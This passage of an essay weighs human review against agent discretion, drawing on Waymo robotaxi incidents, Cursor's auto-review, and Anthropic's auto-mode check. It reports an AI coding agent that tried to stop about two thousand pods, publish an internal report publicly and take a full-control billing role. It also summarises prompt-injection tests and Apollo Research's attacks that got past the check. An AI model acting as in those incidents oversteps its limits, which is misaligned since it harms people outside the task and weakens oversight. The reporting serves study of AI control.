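There is much less evidence from other companies. The coding tool Cursor has a similar feature, in which a small AI model reviews actions that Cursor's existing rules don't cover. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, as Anthropic also found. The reviewing model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, close to the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users reject. The model doesn't get tired, so a low rejection rate is evidently not proof that a reviewer has stopped reading carefully.

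This system interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. Gomes and McPeak contrast this with some business customers who previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked, but the two figures aren't comparable because one counts chats and the other counts actions. Cursor, too, sells the product it is reporting on, and it gives no figure for how much harm gets through.

Cursor's reviewing model can also open files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak explain that a command to run a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains, so the model reads the script. Someone who sees only the command in a prompt has to do the same or guess. Cursor's check therefore gathers some local knowledge itself, which Anthropic's normally doesn't. A reviewer that opened the billing script might see why the duplicates exist, but it would learn of the promise to the auditors only if somebody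 had written it in a file.

Another organisation measured its own staff's attention differently. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts those in which a person typed at least one message. An engineer who typed at 10:02, 10:05 and 10:41 would be credited with 20 minutes of working with the agent. This measures attention more accurately than multiplying the headcount by 40 hours, but it misses long stretches of reading. An engineer who read the coding agent's files for three hours before typing a reply would be credited with only ten minutes.

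The time that agents save may not go into reading either. Transformer's *AI power users can't stop grinding* describes preliminary findings from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's business school, who observed about 200 employees of an American technology company for eight months and found that AI tools consistently made work more intense. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around it. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, but their answer resembles van Creveld's advice that armies reorganize so that they need less information.

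## Incidents: too many questions for the humans, too little context for the agent

When an engineer is slow to answer a coding agent, the company usually loses only time, but a Waymo driverless taxi waiting for an answer may be standing in a junction. A car that is unsure about something can send a question to a remote assistant, whose advice it may use or reject. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a message typically takes 150 milliseconds to reach assistants in the United States and 250 to reach those abroad. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

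### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going, and waited until somebody answered.

*Response of Waymo LLC* (Davidson, Stoddard and Vu, 2026), a filing to the state's utilities regulator, gives the company's version of the day. Some traffic lights were out from about noon, and the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back.

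Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of the kind the regulator counts, in which a car stands for two minutes or more and cannot proceed without outside help. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars also drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

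The city's account is less favorable than Waymo's. A resident reported a stalled Waymo at about 2:30 pm, well before the first trouble in the company's account. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) found that stalled cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The authority reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, but a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once.

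Waymo's telephone line for emergency services jammed too. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported from a city hearing in March that a city dispatcher had spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, state law has required such lines to connect callers to a human within 30 seconds.

### Did the links work?

At first it looked as if the links had failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout had knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights. Two days after the blackout, a Waymo spokesperson wrote that the scale of the outage and "its impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations, a statement that Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) quoted in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*

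In its later explanations (its own article, a January filing and March testimony), Waymo blamed a spike in requests that created a backlog and didn't mention connectivity. This account is easier to believe because blaming the phone network would have been more convenient for Waymo than admitting to a backlog. The timing doesn't settle the matter, because phone masts can run on batteries for a few hours after the power fails. But the cars evidently did get answers, though late. Most likely, the connections were poor in places but mostly worked, and too many cars were sending requests at once.

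Waits grow very quickly once a queue is nearly full, and here the questions also had a common cause. On a normal day, a request for help from a car in Phoenix doesn't make one from San Francisco any more likely, so a few assistants can cover a large fleet. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help with the same problem in the same hour. If Waymo had as many assistants that evening as it had in February, simultaneous requests from one in twelve of the 829 cars would have occupied them all. A company that sets fifty copies of a coding agent to move fifty databases should expect a similar surge of questions, since the copies will probably all run into the duplicate records on the same morning.

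Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right but incomplete, because the rule that made the cars request confirmation was also out of date. Waymo had introduced the confirmations out of caution early on, when it had fewer cars, and kept them as the fleet grew.

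### One fact sent out instead of thousands of questions

Waymo's main fix was to give its cars more information. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there request fewer confirmations. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it could help a car to know about a blackout. Suppose the car sees a traffic light with no colour showing. On an ordinary day, 90 of every 100 such sightings are of dead lights and 10 are of working lights that the cameras misread, perhaps because of glare. The car can be only 90% sure that the light is dead, so it asks a human. In a blackout, dead lights might be 100 times as common while misreadings stay as rare as before. That makes 9,000 dead lights for every 10 misread ones, so a car that knows about the blackout can be 99.9% sure from the same view of the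 junction. Waymo can tell every car about the blackout at once.

So the outage is a good argument against making cars refer this decision to remote assistants, but it also shows the limits of local knowledge. The assistants, who work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, presumably knew little about any junction beyond what the car sent them. The cars had information about the junctions but not about the extent of the blackout. Neither side could do much for the other until somebody sent the cars that information.

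Some decisions that evening did have to be made centrally. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on internet law, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street might mean moving particular cars first. Neither a single car nor an assistant dealing with one car at a time could work out which ones. Headquarters also had to decide whether to take the whole fleet off the road, and its information was poor too. By the time Waymo suspended the service, it had become clear that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

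Regulators did not respond by demanding more human confirmation. In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo to explain its procedures for protecting riders during disruptions, and in August they approved a wider service area (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

### A question that got the wrong answer

Three weeks after the blackout, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a request for help, received a prompt reply and, because of that reply, wrongly passed a school bus that was loading students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the federal government, describes the case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

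The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus.

The car had done the right thing before it asked the remote assistant. The local school district had reported several other Waymos passing stopped buses, and the NTSB has not yet determined the cause of any of these incidents, so this one doesn't show that cars should ignore their assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the industry's use of remote staff, raises the question of whether the assistant saw an outdated picture. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject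 bad advice, but this one didn't. Asking a human is worthwhile only if the human is more likely than the agent to be right, and a person in another state who sees the scene for a few seconds, among many others, may not be.

### Cars in a closed road

In a case that counts against the agent, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another car tried to pass a police traffic break, as Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to the public. The entries had continued despite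 an earlier DMV restriction and Waymo's corrective steps after similar incidents in May.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every area where it offered them. The company said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's November 2026 article on its crash record.

The traffic break is the clearer example of a gap between local and wider facts. Officers weave slowly across the lanes to hold everybody back, usually because something further along the road needs clearing. A driver just behind the patrol cars sees slow vehicles with empty road beyond them, which looks like a good reason to overtake. A human driver can't see why they should stay back, but knows from the police cars weaving across the freeway that there is a reason.

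The construction closures are harder to explain, because the news reports don't establish what the cars detected. The cars may have misread the spot by missing the cones and signs. Or they may have detected them and treated the lane behind as usable, without information that crews were working further in. Either way, the rule that produced too many questions in the blackout, which tells a car to ask when it is unsure, would not have helped if the car was sure.

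Outside information might have helped, as it did with the blackout. Whoever closed that stretch of Route 101 knew when and where, and could in principle have sent Waymo the location. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments want Waymo's software to receive their notices to avoid an area, but Waymo's representative would not commit to this at the March hearing.

The DMV chose a cruder remedy, barring the cars from freeways but letting them keep driving on ordinary streets. This restriction is like the limit on the coding agent's budget in the delegation models, since the regulator could set it without knowing why the cars went wrong. It also prevents freeway trips that the cars would have completed safely.

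### Two thousand pods

Anthropic's announcement of auto mode as the default in Claude Code describes a case more like the customer database one. During a long session inside the company, Claude, the AI model behind the coding agent, tried to stop processes on about two thousand pods, which are groups of running programs that a computing cluster manages as units. Claude had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran.

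Anthropic does not explain why Claude did this or whose jobs they were. Probably the processes looked like leftovers or obstacles to the task, and other people were relying on them. A process may show no sign that a colleague has been waiting three weeks for its result. Hayek conceded that the man on the spot can't decide from local knowledge alone, and a shared cluster is an extreme case, because an agent taking instructions from one person can reach things that belong to many.

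The announcement describes two similar incidents. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude's next idea was to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. When asked to set up read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full control of the account. Each choice would have got around the immediate obstacle, but the problem was its effect on people outside the task, such as strangers who could read the report.

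The check could catch the first incident without information about the training jobs, because a command that stops programs on two thousand pods is alarming whatever those programs are doing. The same check would classify a merge of a few duplicate records as harmless. After the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This reserves the user's attention for sessions where something is evidently going wrong.

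### How much one incident can prove

Someone arguing for more discretion could cite the blackout and the school bus and leave out the rest, while someone arguing for less could do the same with the freeway and the pods. Each incident can still refute a general claim. The blackout shows that a fast link is not enough to make referral work, and the freeway closures show that being on the spot is not enough to decide well.

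But incidents alone don't show whether Waymo's cars ask for help too much or too little. That depends on how often they ask and how often the answer improves on what the car would have done. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars ask for help, and all seven refused to answer. Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the city, but that figure doesn't separate what the cars decided from what the assistants did.

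The public also hears about some incidents more than others, because people can film a car that blocks a street but have nothing to film when a question keeps a car out of trouble. Anthropic picked its three cases to show the check working and did not list the cases the check missed.

Correcting for the latest failure can also be dangerous. Waymo responded to the blackout by letting its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces delays with little extra danger if the blackout label is right, but if the label is wrong or a day old, hundreds of cars will cross too decisively at the same time.

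### False and planted facts

The local information an agent finds can also be false. The coding agent might read an old comment describing a billing rule that the company has since dropped. Someone may also write text to mislead the agent. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message so that an AI system will follow them. Agents gain local knowledge by reading widely, but this also exposes them to such attacks.

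Anthropic commissioned a test of this from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models using auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded with the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and 19% with no reviewer. Anthropic was testing a rival's product as well as its own, OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, and the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. The low figures are still encouraging, though a real attacker can keep trying new texts.

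Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately wrote attacks on the check itself. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. The check had done worse when it also saw what the agent had written and read, perhaps because extra information helps a reviewer when neither the agent nor an outsider can write it, and hurts otherwise. An engineer deciding about the duplicates would likewise do better to look up the contract records than to read the agent's description of them.

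### Limited context as a reason for caution

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. It lists differences between Claude's position and a human professional's, including that Claude often can't verify whom it is dealing with, see the broader situation, or stop to consult a colleague. Because its information is so limited, Claude "may need to be unusually cautious about high-stakes behavior".

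The constitution recognises, however, that waiting for a human during a long task can waste a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways around that, such as asking the question and carrying on with other work, or making choices that people can easily undo. It calls for special care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. The coding agent could follow this advice by copying every record unmerged, sending the engineer its question about the duplicates, and leaving the old database alone until somebody replies.

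That works if the agent recognises which step is destructive. An agent that mistakes two thousand pods for leftovers has no reason to think deleting them is destructive, so telling it to be careful with high-stakes actions won't help much. A separate check, or a limit on what the agent can access, doesn't depend on the agent noticing the danger.
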